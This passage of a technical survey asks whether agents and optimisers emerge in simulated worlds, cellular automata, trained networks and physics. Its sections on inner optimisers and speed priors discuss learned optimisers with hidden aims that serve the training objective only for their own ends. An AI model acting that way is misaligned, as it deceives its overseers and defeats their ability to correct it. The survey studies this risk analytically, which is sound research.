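| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

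Because there were only four runs per row, Bejjani and colleagues added 192 runs at two of the sizes. At any given time, a population in the smaller world was about 25 times as likely to die out as one in the larger world. Mining appeared about 6 times as fast in the larger world, and about 35 times as fast with a compass, though the last figure could plausibly be from 14 to 89. A larger population produces more mutations and is less likely to die out before a useful one appears. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, gives the second reason in John's (2026) article *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, saying that a large population is harder to wipe out with an early accident.

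In a separate experiment in open water, some agents could also see the 7-by-7 square of cells around them. In worlds 512 cells wide, their populations averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for agents without vision. The agents with vision spent less time moving and more time eating. They also attacked a third as often, but killed about twice as many agents per attack. Kills per attack is a poor measure of skill, because one attack kills everything in a 3-by-3 square, and agents without vision sometimes crowded into corners, where a careless attack could kill several at once. In the smallest worlds in this experiment, agents without vision killed more per attack than agents with it.

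The miners' networks have no memory, so their long trips out and back, which look like planning, are responses to what they sense at each moment, including how much water and biomass they carry. The rule "Walk inland when your water is full, and towards the sea when it is low" would be enough to produce these trips. Results from other landscapes fit this reading. With a compass, mining appeared in all four runs on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. It appeared in three of four runs beside a channel and two of four beside a lake, where no such simple rule works. Selection without rewards found useful behaviour in these worlds, but the evidence supports well-adapted fixed responses rather than agents that compare possible futures. Walsman wants to know what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and says nobody knows yet.

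### Agents in continuous cellular automata

*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) looked for agents in a world that contains only cells, whereas the Harvard agents had bodies from the start. It used Lenia, a family of cellular automata similar to the Game of Life, in which cells take a continuous range of values instead of being live or dead. Earlier researchers had found moving patterns in Lenia by hand, but these often fell apart when they hit something, much as a glider does in Life.

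Hamon and colleagues added a second layer of cells that act as solid obstacles. A pattern can sense an obstacle only by touch, when the obstacle deforms it. They then searched for an update rule and a starting pattern that would together produce something able to cross the grid. The search repeats four steps:

1. choose a target position for the pattern to reach by the end of a run;
2. take the rule and starting pattern from an earlier attempt that came close;
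3. place obstacles at random and adjust the rule and the pattern by gradient descent, so that the result ends nearer the target;
4. store what happened, and choose a new target, gradually making the targets harder.

The search found compact patterns that move forward, change shape when they hit an obstacle, then recover and keep moving. They also survived conditions not used in the search, such as a change of scale, random cell update times, and collisions with one another. When several shared a grid, some attracted each other and some reproduced. By the basin-of-attraction test, they are much stronger optimisers than a glider because they return to their form and keep moving after many kinds of damage.

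These patterns are weaker evidence about emergence. The search picked targets, measured failure and corrected the rule, so it supplied the optimisation that a theory of emergence should explain as arising within the program itself. Hamon and colleagues report that random rules rarely produce a compact pattern, and even more rarely one that moves. Their result supports the claim that some local rules permit robust, responsive patterns, but does not estimate how common such rules are. The patterns also respond only to what touches them, so they are more like the bacterium than a planner.

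### Where theory and experiment agree

Both the theorems and the experiments suggest that the surroundings must vary in ways that matter, and that something the agent can sense must reveal the variation. A small calculation shows how the two conditions fit together. Suppose food is on the left with probability q and otherwise on the right, and a cue points to the correct side with probability r. An animal that ignores the cue and always goes to the likelier side succeeds with probability max(q, 1 − q). An animal that follows the cue succeeds with probability r, but the sense organ and the extra processing cost it c, measured in the same units. Selection favours responding to the cue only if

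$$r-c>\max(q,\,1-q)$$

If food is on the left 90% of the time, a cue that is accurate 75% of the time is useless even if there is no penalty for using it. If food is equally likely to be on either side, the same cue is worth using as long as the penalty is below 0.25.

The compass cue makes the difference in the beach experiment. Without it, an agent on bare land senses the same thing whether it is facing the sea or walking away from it. The two situations require opposite actions, and Nayebi's theorem penalises this kind of confusion. An agent with memory could presumably have managed without a compass by turning round and retracing its steps, but these agents had no memory. In Lenia, the variation came from the random obstacles. Patterns that people had found on an empty grid had never needed to cope with collisions, and they usually failed when they hit something.

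For selection to favour a model over a set of separate responses, the theorems also require many possible goals, consequences several steps ahead, and too little room to list an answer for every case. Neither experiment combined all these conditions. In the experiments, the population also had to be large enough to survive until a useful mutation appeared, a condition the theorems omit.

Most of the replicator soups don't meet the first condition. In BFF, a copying loop works on nearly every partner, so q is close to 1 and a sense organ would bring too little benefit for selection to favour it. Cicala and colleagues made their Z80 soup more demanding by favouring programs that could evaluate a polynomial, but a program can do that with a fixed formula. Selection in a soup would favour anything like planning only if the right action depended on facts that a program could discover before acting,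 and kept changing faster than mutation could supply new fixed responses.

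## How limits on program length and running time change what a search finds

A planner can be far shorter than a table of the same responses, but it takes longer to run. Which one a search finds therefore depends on how the search penalises length and running time.

Suppose a program has to print the route through a maze, and it receives a map of the maze as input. The route passes 1,000 junctions, with two ways to go at each. Three programs can do this:

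- a list stores the 1,000 turns and adds 50 bits of code to print them;
- brute force tries every sequence of 1,000 turns until one fits the map, which takes 300 bits of code;
- backtracking follows a passage to a dead end, returns to the last junction with an untried way and continues, which takes 400 bits of code.

The lengths and step counts are invented but plausible. The last three columns give each program's total penalty in bits, with running time counted in three different ways.

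| Program | Steps | Length only | Length + log₂ of steps | Length + 1 bit per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2^10 | 1,050 | 1,060 | 1,051 |
| Brute force | 2^1,010 | 300 | 1,310 | about 2^1,000 |
| Backtracking | 2^20 | 400 | 420 | 1,449 |

A different program wins under each rule. If running time is ignored, as in the universal prior, brute force wins, although no physical computer could finish the run. Backtracking wins if the penalty grows with the logarithm of running time, and the list wins if every step adds the same penalty. But the list needs another 1,000 bits for each new maze, while backtracking needs none. With two mazes, backtracking wins even under the per-step penalty, applied to the average number of steps.

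### Conditions for an inner optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used a maze to make the same point about length in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A search that rewards short programs might find a general maze solver even if it tested programs on only one maze. They studied when training a neural network, which is a search over the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, produces a network that is itself an optimiser.

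"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because only its designer did any searching.

Their main argument is that varied tasks favour inner optimisers. Suppose the outer search can supply P bits of optimisation, in Yudkowsky's sense, and the task comes in N versions that each need a completely different policy. Building a system that does x bits of optimisation for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. The outer search has to divide the rest among all N versions, while the inner search can devote its full x bits to whichever version it faces. The optimisation applied to each version is then

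$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

For example, let P be a million bits, and suppose each bit of inner optimisation requires 1,000 bits from the outer search. Using all of P to build an inner search then supplies 1,000 bits per version, however many versions there are. Tuning a separate response to each version supplies 10,000 bits per version when there are 100 versions, but 100 bits when there are 10,000. The inner search supplies more once N exceeds 1,000.

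Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that the versions have nothing in common. A single rule of thumb, like the bacterium's, can cover many versions, so the important number is how many versions simple rules don't cover.

They also proposed several conditions on the outer search:

- it can reach the inner optimiser through a series of small changes, nearly all of which improve performance;
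- the systems it considers can express a search procedure, which a table with a separate entry for each input cannot;
- it favours short or simple solutions;
- it does not charge heavily for running time;
- the systems have memory, so they can spread a long computation over many steps.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet, because an incomplete search procedure is often useless. The third may have been easier for evolution to meet, because a genome specifies a brain only indirectly and is too small to list every connection.

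### Tests on trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory in 2019 because they had no clear example of an inner optimiser that had arisen by itself. Researchers have since tested some of the conditions, most thoroughly the one about variety.

Many of these tests use in-context learning, in which a network works out a new task from examples in its input, without changing its adjustable numbers. A network trained on a fixed set of tasks can succeed by memorising them or by learning a general method. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Each task corresponded to a direction in space within a set angle of a central direction. When the training tasks had too little variety, the networks did badly even on new tasks of the same kind. With more variety, they did well on those new tasks but failed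 on tasks from nearly the opposite direction. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees and there were enough tasks, they succeeded on both.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the threshold as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. Memorising almost always fits the training data better, but it requires a more complex solution as the number of tasks grows. With few tasks, a network may find the general method first and later switch to memorising, as the advantage of memorising builds up. With many tasks, this switch takes so long that it may never happen during training. Wider networks memorise more, and the paper attributes this to a weaker penalty on complexity. Extra capacity can therefore favour memorising over a general method, even though a network needs some capacity to express the general method.

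*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that a network will never switch to memorising if the variety of its training tasks is above a critical level. Two ways of estimating that level gave consistent answers. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives similar behaviour from equations. In that model, the error on new tasks eventually rises during training if there are few training tasks, and falls steadily if there are many. Tasks with more dimensions need more variety for the error to keep falling.

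These experiments support the claim that there is a threshold, but the general method in them is a way of fitting data, so they provide little evidence about agents. Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure. The network's internal activity seems to lay out routes from boxes to targets first and then add the player's moves, with far fewer mistakes in the box routes.

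*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces a planning mechanism in a Sokoban network with memory. Some parts of the network mark possible paths, and others extend the marks or weaken them when a path fails. By interfering with this mechanism, the researchers made the network take the longer of two paths, which is evidence that it uses these plans rather than merely recording them. They conclude that agentic inner optimisers exist. Training by small steps can produce a planner, at least for this game. But people chose a game that rewards planning and a network with memory, so we cannot infer from this result how often planners arise in a broader class of tasks or programs.

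### Can the smallest circuit contain an inner optimiser?

If a preference for short programs encourages inner optimisers, penalising computation might remove them. Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops, offer a clean way to study this. The number of gates reflects both program length and running time, because each gate adds to the description and is evaluated only once. In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could be an inner optimiser with aims of its own.

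An intuitive argument suggests that the smallest circuit that predicts the weather correctly could not contain an agent that chooses to predict well. Suppose a circuit of a million gates contains an agent that predicts correctly because it has worked out that good predictors survive. The agent uses 1,000 gates to decide whether to predict well, and in this task the answer is always yes. If we replace those gates with a fixed yes, we get a circuit of 999,000 gates that predicts equally well and has no way to decide to stop. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest.

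Christiano offered this as an intuition, and it falls short of a proof for three reasons. First, nobody has defined "contains an agent" precisely enough for a theorem about circuits. Second, the gates that determine whether to predict may be mixed with the gates that make the predictions, perhaps as thoroughly as if encrypted, so there is no efficient general method for removing them. A proof only has to show that a smaller circuit exists, but it is hard to see how to do that without such a method. Third, some tasks require an agent. If a circuit must simulate any program it receives for a fixed number of steps, and the program simulates a person, even the smallest circuit will contain an agent on that input.

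The argument also removes only the agent's reasons for doing the task and leaves any search for how to do it. Hubinger and colleagues made a stronger conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the one with the fewest gates in sequence can be an inner optimiser of any kind.

Hubinger later argued that even the smallest circuit could produce an agent with unwanted aims. The construction starts from two assumptions. First, there is a set of m tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches some average score works by learning: it takes the data for a task, searches for a good policy and runs it. Second, on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is an agent that performs well only for its own reasons. Now combine the tasks into one larger task T*, in which a random draw decides which of them the circuit must do. The expected score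 of a circuit π on the larger task is

$$V_{T^*}(\pi)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}V_{T_i}(\pi)$$

This equals its average score on the separate tasks, so the smallest circuit that reaches the required score is also the same. On at least one input, that circuit finds and runs the unwanted agent.

The calculation is correct but would work for any property of a policy, so the conclusion is only as strong as the two assumptions. Critics have mostly attacked the first, arguing that if learning finds a good policy, a faster circuit could have that policy built in.

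In the maze example, a million steps of backtracking might take 20 million gates, because a circuit needs separate gates for every step. Storing the routes takes roughly 1,000 gates per maze, so beyond about 20,000 mazes the circuit that searches is smaller than the one that stores routes. This also counts against the stronger conjecture, although a cleverer circuit that avoids both methods might be smaller still. Unlike a circuit, an ordinary program can store a huge table and read only the entry it needs, so a penalty on running time alone penalises tables much less than a penalty on gates does.

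### The speed prior

Schmidhuber's speed prior, an alternative to the universal prior, is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 5, for example, a 3-bit program runs for four steps and a 5-bit program for one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and has half the weight in the prior.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, this gives the first of the following formulas. They proposed the second as a variant:

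$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Both sums cover the programs whose output begins with x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to produce x.

To see how these differ from the universal prior, suppose two programs produce the same output. The first simulates a world and reads the data out of it. It is 128 bits long, as in Xu's estimate for the Game of Life, and runs for 2^200 steps. The second is 300 bits long and computes the data directly in 2^10 steps.

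| Distribution | Weight of the simulated world | Weight of the direct program | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^−128 | 2^−300 | Simulated world, by 2^172 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−456 | 2^−610 | Simulated world, by 2^154 |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2^−328 | 2^−310 | Direct program, by 2^18 |

The original speed prior still strongly favours the slow program here, because it counts length twice and running time only once. If the data keep growing, it eventually favours fast programs, since the gap in running time can widen without limit while the lengths stay fixed.

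Penalising programs for longer running times also changes what we can compute. Filan and colleagues proved that, under their variant, all the strings that no program can produce within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. The same reasoning applies to agents if we give each program the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, where t is now the number of steps before an agent first appears in its output region and ℓ is the number of bits it has read by then. Programs that take more than T steps to produce an agent contribute less than 1/T in total. We can therefore compute the combined weight of all agent-producing programs to within 1/T by running every program for T steps, which is a finite task because a program can read at most T bits in that time. The corresponding total under the universal prior, Ω_A, is uncomputable.

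The gain is smaller than it looks. If agents typically need 2^200 steps to appear, the total is tiny however many programs produce them, and we would have to run programs for at least that long to learn anything about it. The answer also depends more heavily on the choice of machine. Translating a program adds a fixed number of bits to its length, but it may square the running time. A run of 2^200 steps would then become one of 2^400, which adds 200 bits to the penalty, and this addition grows without limit as runs get longer.

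### Can a fast program contain a slow search?

*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* argues that searching for an answer gives a program no advantage over storing it if programs have the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. Finding a k-bit answer by brute force takes about 2^k steps, which lowers the weight about as much as adding k bits to store the answer. A smarter search would take fewer steps, but the essay assumes that its built-in knowledge would lengthen the program enough to cancel the gain. A program containing an agent that finds the answer would then never have more weight than one that stores the answer.

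The essay calls this argument "very fake", and a reply gave the counterexample of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, where each unknown is 0 or 1. Brute force needs up to 2^1,000 attempts. The elimination method taught in schools needs about a billion steps, which adds 30 bits, and its program doesn't need to be longer for 1,000 unknowns than for ten. Backtracking has the same kind of advantage over brute force in the maze. The assumption is more plausible for problems that probably have no fast general method, but even then the tie depends on the formula. Under Schmidhuber's original weights, storing k bits adds 2k, so brute force beats the list of turns in the maze by about 500 bits.

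A related argument concerns facts that an agent could either store or work out again each time it runs. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares an optimiser that stores the objective it was trained on with one that stores only a simpler aim of its own. The second has to work out in every run that serving the training objective will help it achieve that aim. It is shorter but slower, so which optimiser the search favours depends on how heavily it penalises extra length relative to extra running time. The essay tentatively suggests that storing a fact usually incurs the smaller total penalty, because working it out means considering several wrong candidates first.

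That guess requires a much heavier penalty on running time than either speed prior imposes. If a program that runs for a million steps takes a million more to work out a 100-bit fact instead of storing it, the logarithmic penalty rises by one bit and the program gets 100 bits shorter. Storing the fact gives a lower total penalty only if the search adds more than one bit per 10,000 extra steps. Memory makes even a heavy penalty less effective, as Hubinger pointed out in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, because an agent can work out the fact once and keep it.

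The result of a search also depends on whether it limits a program's longest running time or its average. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews an argument that limiting the longest run leaves room for unwanted reasoning on easy inputs. If the hardest input takes a million steps and an easy one takes 10,000, a program can use 990,000 steps for something else on the easy input without exceeding the limit. A penalty on average running time would count those extra steps against the program.

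Hubinger's most general objection is that the fastest way to search for an algorithm does not find the fastest algorithm. A quick search takes the first candidate that works, and the easiest candidates to reach probably have short descriptions. A program selected for its speed could therefore choose a slow but simple inner program when given a new task. Nobody has found a penalty that reliably carries over from the outer search to the inner one. Hubinger acknowledges that the problem may not be limited to speed, because the simplest search procedure might not use the same standard of simplicity as the search that selected it.

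### Where the threshold lies

The disagreements are mostly about the size of a few quantities. Suppose a system faces N situations, and each needs r bits of stored instructions after simple rules have done what they can. Let s be the length of the shortest general search procedure that handles them, t its running time, and g(t) the charge for that time in bits. If looking up an answer is nearly free, the inner search is cheaper when

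$$N\,r>s+g(t)$$

In the maze, r is 1,000 bits and s is 400. With a penalty of one bit per 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 1,449, so two mazes are enough. If a rule of thumb handles every situation, r is close to zero and no amount of variety will make the search worthwhile.

A theory of emergence would have to predict r and s for a whole class of worlds, and nobody can yet do this for even one interesting world. It would also have to predict the penalty for running time, which depends on features of the world such as energy use, competitors that act sooner and limits on each run. Because the inequality only compares finished systems, the theory would also need the probability that selection can reach the search procedure through working intermediate forms.

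In the BFF soup, s can be at most 512 bits, the length of a whole program. Ten two-way choices give 1,024 possible plans, and the limit of 8,192 steps per run leaves eight steps to generate and evaluate each one.

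## Proposed general laws from physics, information theory and computation

Several proposed principles can be stated in one line and are meant to cover every kind of organised or goal-directed behaviour. To serve as a theory of emergence, a principle must let someone who knows only the rule of a new world predict, before running that world, whether agents will appear. A true principle can fail this test because it only describes how a system behaves once it exists, or because it is about complexity, which a world can have without agents.

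### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most ambitious of these proposals. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from the question "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist.

They begin by defining a thing. Divide the variables that describe the world into internal states μ, external states η, and blanket states b that lie between them. For a living cell, the blanket is roughly the membrane. There is a thing wherever the blanket separates the inside from the outside statistically:

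$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

A Markov blanket separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside.

The second assumption is that the whole system has reached a steady state, so the probability p(x) of finding it in state x no longer changes. In the simplest case, its average motion is then

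$$f(x)=(Q-\Gamma)\,\nabla\Im(x),\qquad \Im(x)=-\ln p(x)$$

ℑ is the surprisal, which is high for states that the system rarely occupies. The term with Γ, the strength of random disturbances, moves the system towards less surprising states. The term with Q moves it among equally surprising states.

Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston interprets that internal state as encoding a belief about the external states, so a system that drifts back to its usual states appears to correct its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Free energy is the surprisal plus a penalty for the gap between the encoded belief and the correct one.

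The formula for motion also fits a microscopic bead in a bowl of water, jostled by molecules. The bead spends most of its time near the bottom, which makes the bottom the least surprising place, and the formula correctly predicts that the bead will drift towards it. Gravity explains the drift just as well. Friston and colleagues compare their principle to the principle of least action in physics, which describes the path of every thrown ball but not how to throw one. They accept that their principle, as a mathematical statement, is not falsifiable. To predict what a particular system will do, a researcher has to add a model of that system, which can be wrong.

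Earlier versions of the free energy principle had a more ambitious aim. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, note that the papers they criticise tried to identify the conditions under which agents emerge in a random process. These papers used two definitions of a blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside have no direct influence on each other, and the other requires that they are statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other. They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma, which states that such a system's motion can always be rewritten as a reduction of free energy.

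Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted some of these points but replied that none undermined the principle. They restricted it to blankets that arise because each part of a system is influenced by only some of the others, a condition that early versions had not made explicit. This repairs the argument but narrows it, so its generality depends on how many systems have such blankets.

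Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the simplest suitable systems, whose parts influence each other weakly and in proportion to their states. Very few met the principle's requirements, and those that did needed a symmetry between agent and environment that living things rarely have. The average motion in the theory can also differ greatly from the system's actual motion. In one example, the system spirals in towards a point, while the average motion for a given blanket state leads away from that point. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted most of the derivations and conjectured that a version of the theory based on whole paths through time, instead of states at one moment, would avoid the problem.

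### A test on spots that divide

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested the blanket condition on replicators in the Gray–Scott system, which consists of just two equations for chemicals that react and spread. With suitable settings, the system produces spots that grow, divide, compete for raw material and die.

Pearson used about 96,000 observations to measure the statistical dependence between the concentration in a spot's core and the concentration just outside the spot, and found 0.075 nats, or about 0.11 bits. Accounting for a good blanket should reduce this almost to zero. Accounting for the concentrations at the boundary lowered it only to 0.061 nats, but accounting for the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it to 0.130.

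A much thicker blanket did work. Once Pearson took into account a band about as wide as a spot's radius, the core's state gave almost no further information about what lay beyond the band. But the same was true of empty disks between the spots, which needed only a thinner band. The thick blanket therefore works because chemicals spread locally, and it doesn't distinguish a replicator from an empty patch.

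In the Game of Life, a square ring one cell thick can be drawn around any region of a random grid. If a dead cell in the middle of one side comes alive while its neighbours on the ring are dead, exactly three of its other neighbours must have been live, so if we learn that two were inside, we know that one was outside. Knowing the ring's history therefore creates a dependence between the inside and the outside, much as the flow of chemicals did in Pearson's test. If the ring is two cells thick, no cell in it touches both sides, and the inside and the outside are exactly independent given the ring's whole history. This is true of every such ring, whether or not it surrounds a structure such as a glider or a computer. The example shows that blankets can be too common to pick out agents, though it doesn't refute Friston's condition, which concerns noisy systems at a single moment.

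Pearson also fitted a free energy to the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, but so did the difference between a spot's shape and the average shape, which is a much simpler quantity. A free energy that behaves as expected is therefore poor evidence that anything is making inferences.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, a 2025 defence of the approach, attributes many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on fixed blankets, which do not suit flames or organisms. But Pearson redrew the spots' boundaries in every frame, so movement alone does not explain why the thin blankets failed. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses Markov blankets in its own theory of agency, treats them as redescriptions of a system rather than first principles from which one can deduce agency. This also holds for a new world, because someone must find a thing in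 it before the principle can describe that thing.

### Heat and self-replication

The physicist Jeremy England started from the fact that replication is hard to undo. A bacterium readily becomes two, but two bacteria almost never become one bacterium and a supply of food. In physics, the more entropy a process produces, the less likely its reverse can be. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used this to find the least heat that a replicator must release. In its best-known form, the result is

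$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}}\ge\ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where g is the rate at which a replicator copies itself, δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its raw materials, and Δs_tot is the total entropy produced in making one copy.

England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and takes about four years to decay. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole of copies, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that its minimum would be 16, which means it could not copy itself that fast using the same reaction. England also estimated that a fast-growing *E. coli* bacterium releases less than three times its minimum heat.

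Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the underlying relation in another way and judged it to rest on serious physical ideas. The problem lies in its application to replicators. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended the bound from one replicator to a population of n:

$$\sigma\ge\ln\frac{g}{\delta}+\ln n$$

Here σ is the part of the entropy production that is the same for every copy. For England's RNA, ln(g/δ) is about 10.5. With 10^15 molecules in a test tube, the minimum would be about 45, and it would rise without limit as the population grew. No replicator can meet that requirement, so g and δ can't both be fixed rates per replicator. A molecule that speeds up its own formation also speeds up the reverse reaction, which therefore becomes more common as the population grows.

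Real replicators usually decay in some other way. A dead bacterium, for example, does not turn back into sugar and oxygen. Kolchinsky points out that if death and replication are separate processes, no general law connects their rates. If we nevertheless put the observed death rate of *E. coli* into England's formula, the minimum entropy production is 7.6 units, while the bacterium produces about 330 billion.

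England's later work concerns which structures form at all. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider matter driven by an outside force, such as light or vibration, that could end up in arrangement II or III. They compare the probabilities of the two outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{P(\mathrm{II})}{P(\mathrm{III})}=\Delta\ln\Omega+\Delta\ln R+\Delta\Psi-\Delta\Phi$$

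Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω is the number of microscopic states that count as the outcome, and R is the probability of going back to the start when the process runs in reverse. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies. Other things being equal, matter tends to reach arrangements that form by reliably absorbing and releasing energy. This is known as dissipative adaptation, and it doesn't require anything to copy itself.

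Their own example is far from agency, because it involves only a particle with no goal. The particle sits between two energy wells, and an outside force makes the left well and its barrier move up and down. If the barriers are ten times as high as the typical thermal energy, the particle is up to 148 times as likely to hop left as right, depending on the point in the cycle. It releases heat when it hops left, in agreement with the formula.

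Perunov and colleagues admit that someone who needs to know R might as well run a full simulation. They then restrict the formula to typical paths, which makes it easier to interpret but does not supply the missing probabilities for a new system. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes dissipative adaptation as still somewhat controversial and mentions a case where matter settled into states that were worse at absorbing energy. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) states that some molecular motors become less efficient when driven harder.

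Releasing energy is also different from staying alive. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a pattern such as the rolling currents in a heated liquid uses up the temperature difference that sustains it, whereas an agent acts to preserve itself. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) looks for conditions under which a bias towards histories that release more energy would favour replicators able to evolve. This is closer to a prediction, but it covers only replicators, which are still far from agents.

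These physical results don't apply directly to the Game of Life. Its rule has no energy or temperature, and different grids can lead to the same next grid, so the rule can't run in reverse. The results could help with programs that simulate reversible physics, but a theory of emergence has to cover other programs too.

### Information that a system needs to survive

In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to measure whether information matters to the system that has it. They called it semantic information. Take a system and its surroundings, destroy some of the correlation between them, and see how well the system survives. They measure survival by how low the system's entropy is at a later time τ, because a living body keeps to a small set of possible states and a decayed one does not. The value of the information is

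$$\Delta V=S_{\text{scrambled}}(\tau)-S_{\text{actual}}(\tau)$$

where S is the system's entropy. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that leaves survival as good as before.

Suppose an animal's brain holds one bit about which of two places has food and five bits about the colours of nearby stones. With the food bit the animal always survives, and without it the animal survives only half the time. Suppose also that a living animal has 10 bits of entropy and a decayed one has 30. Scrambling all six bits raises the entropy from 10 bits to 21, because the average of 10 and 30 is 20 and uncertainty about whether the animal is alive adds one more bit. The information is therefore worth 11 bits of entropy. Scrambling only the five bits about stones changes nothing, so one of the animal's six bits is semantic information.

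Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggested finding agents by searching for divisions of a world into system and surroundings that give high semantic information. This improves on the Markov blanket criterion because it counts a correlation only if it helps the system last. But some lifeless things also meet this standard. After years of storms, the rocks left on a beach lie mostly in sheltered places. If someone moved them at random, the waves would break more of them, so their positions contain information that helps them stay intact.

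Requiring a high score can exclude such cases, as with other definitions of agency by interpretation. Forecasting is a larger problem, because the calculation requires the system's future both with and without the correlation. For a new rule, one would have to run it, choose a boundary and a time τ, and then run it again. Semantic information could still be a good way to detect agents in a simulation that already contains them.

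### Functional information

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law in 2023 that covers stars and minerals as well as life. It uses a quantity that Hazen and others had defined in 2007. Choose a function, such as binding to a molecule, and find the fraction F of all possible configurations that perform it at least to degree E. The functional information is

$$I(E)=-\log_2F(E)$$

This is Yudkowsky's optimisation power with a function in place of a preference. For replication among Avida's eight-instruction programs, it is 27.8 bits.

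According to the proposed law, functional information increases when many configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues use "selection" broadly to include the survival of whatever is stable, the survival of processes that keep themselves going, and the advantage of being able to produce new things.

The debris left in the Game of Life shows how weak the broad version of the law is. A three-by-three square on an otherwise empty grid can hold 512 patterns. If the function is to stay the same at the next step, only 12 of them perform it: the empty square, four positions of the block, and seven arrangements of three other small shapes. The functional information is therefore log₂(512/12), or about 5.4 bits. As a random grid settles, stable patterns like these replace unstable ones, and functional information rises as the law predicts, even though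 the result is mostly debris.

The main objection to the law is that functional information depends on the function, which someone has to choose. Wong and colleagues accept that function depends on context, and they offer persistence as one that applies to any system. Using persistence makes the law more general, but debris performs that function better than any other. The law also assumes that selection is already happening, but for a new rule we don't know whether selection will start. Nor does the law determine whether an increase in functional information will stop after 5 bits or continue for billions.

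### Wolfram's principle and contests between programs

Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, from *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is the conjecture that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. Even an automaton as simple as rule 110 is universal, which supports the conjecture.

If the principle is true, worlds in which agents are possible are very common among short programs. But universality alone doesn't guarantee even replicators, as the automaton built by Cotler and colleagues showed. The principle also implies that a turbulent fluid's computations are as sophisticated as a brain's. Wolfram welcomes this consequence, but it means that computational sophistication can't distinguish agents from everything else.

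Wolfram's experiments in *Games between Programs* are more informative about selection. He ran contests between all the smallest programs of one type. Each program has a few internal states, changes state according to its opponent's last move, and plays the move attached to its new state. In the main game, the first player wins a point when the two moves match and loses one when they differ.

There are 22 distinct programs with two states and 956 with three. Among the 956, Wolfram found no strong relation between a program's score and how complex its behaviour was. Adding a third state raised the best average score against all the two-state programs from 0.151 to 0.593 points per move.

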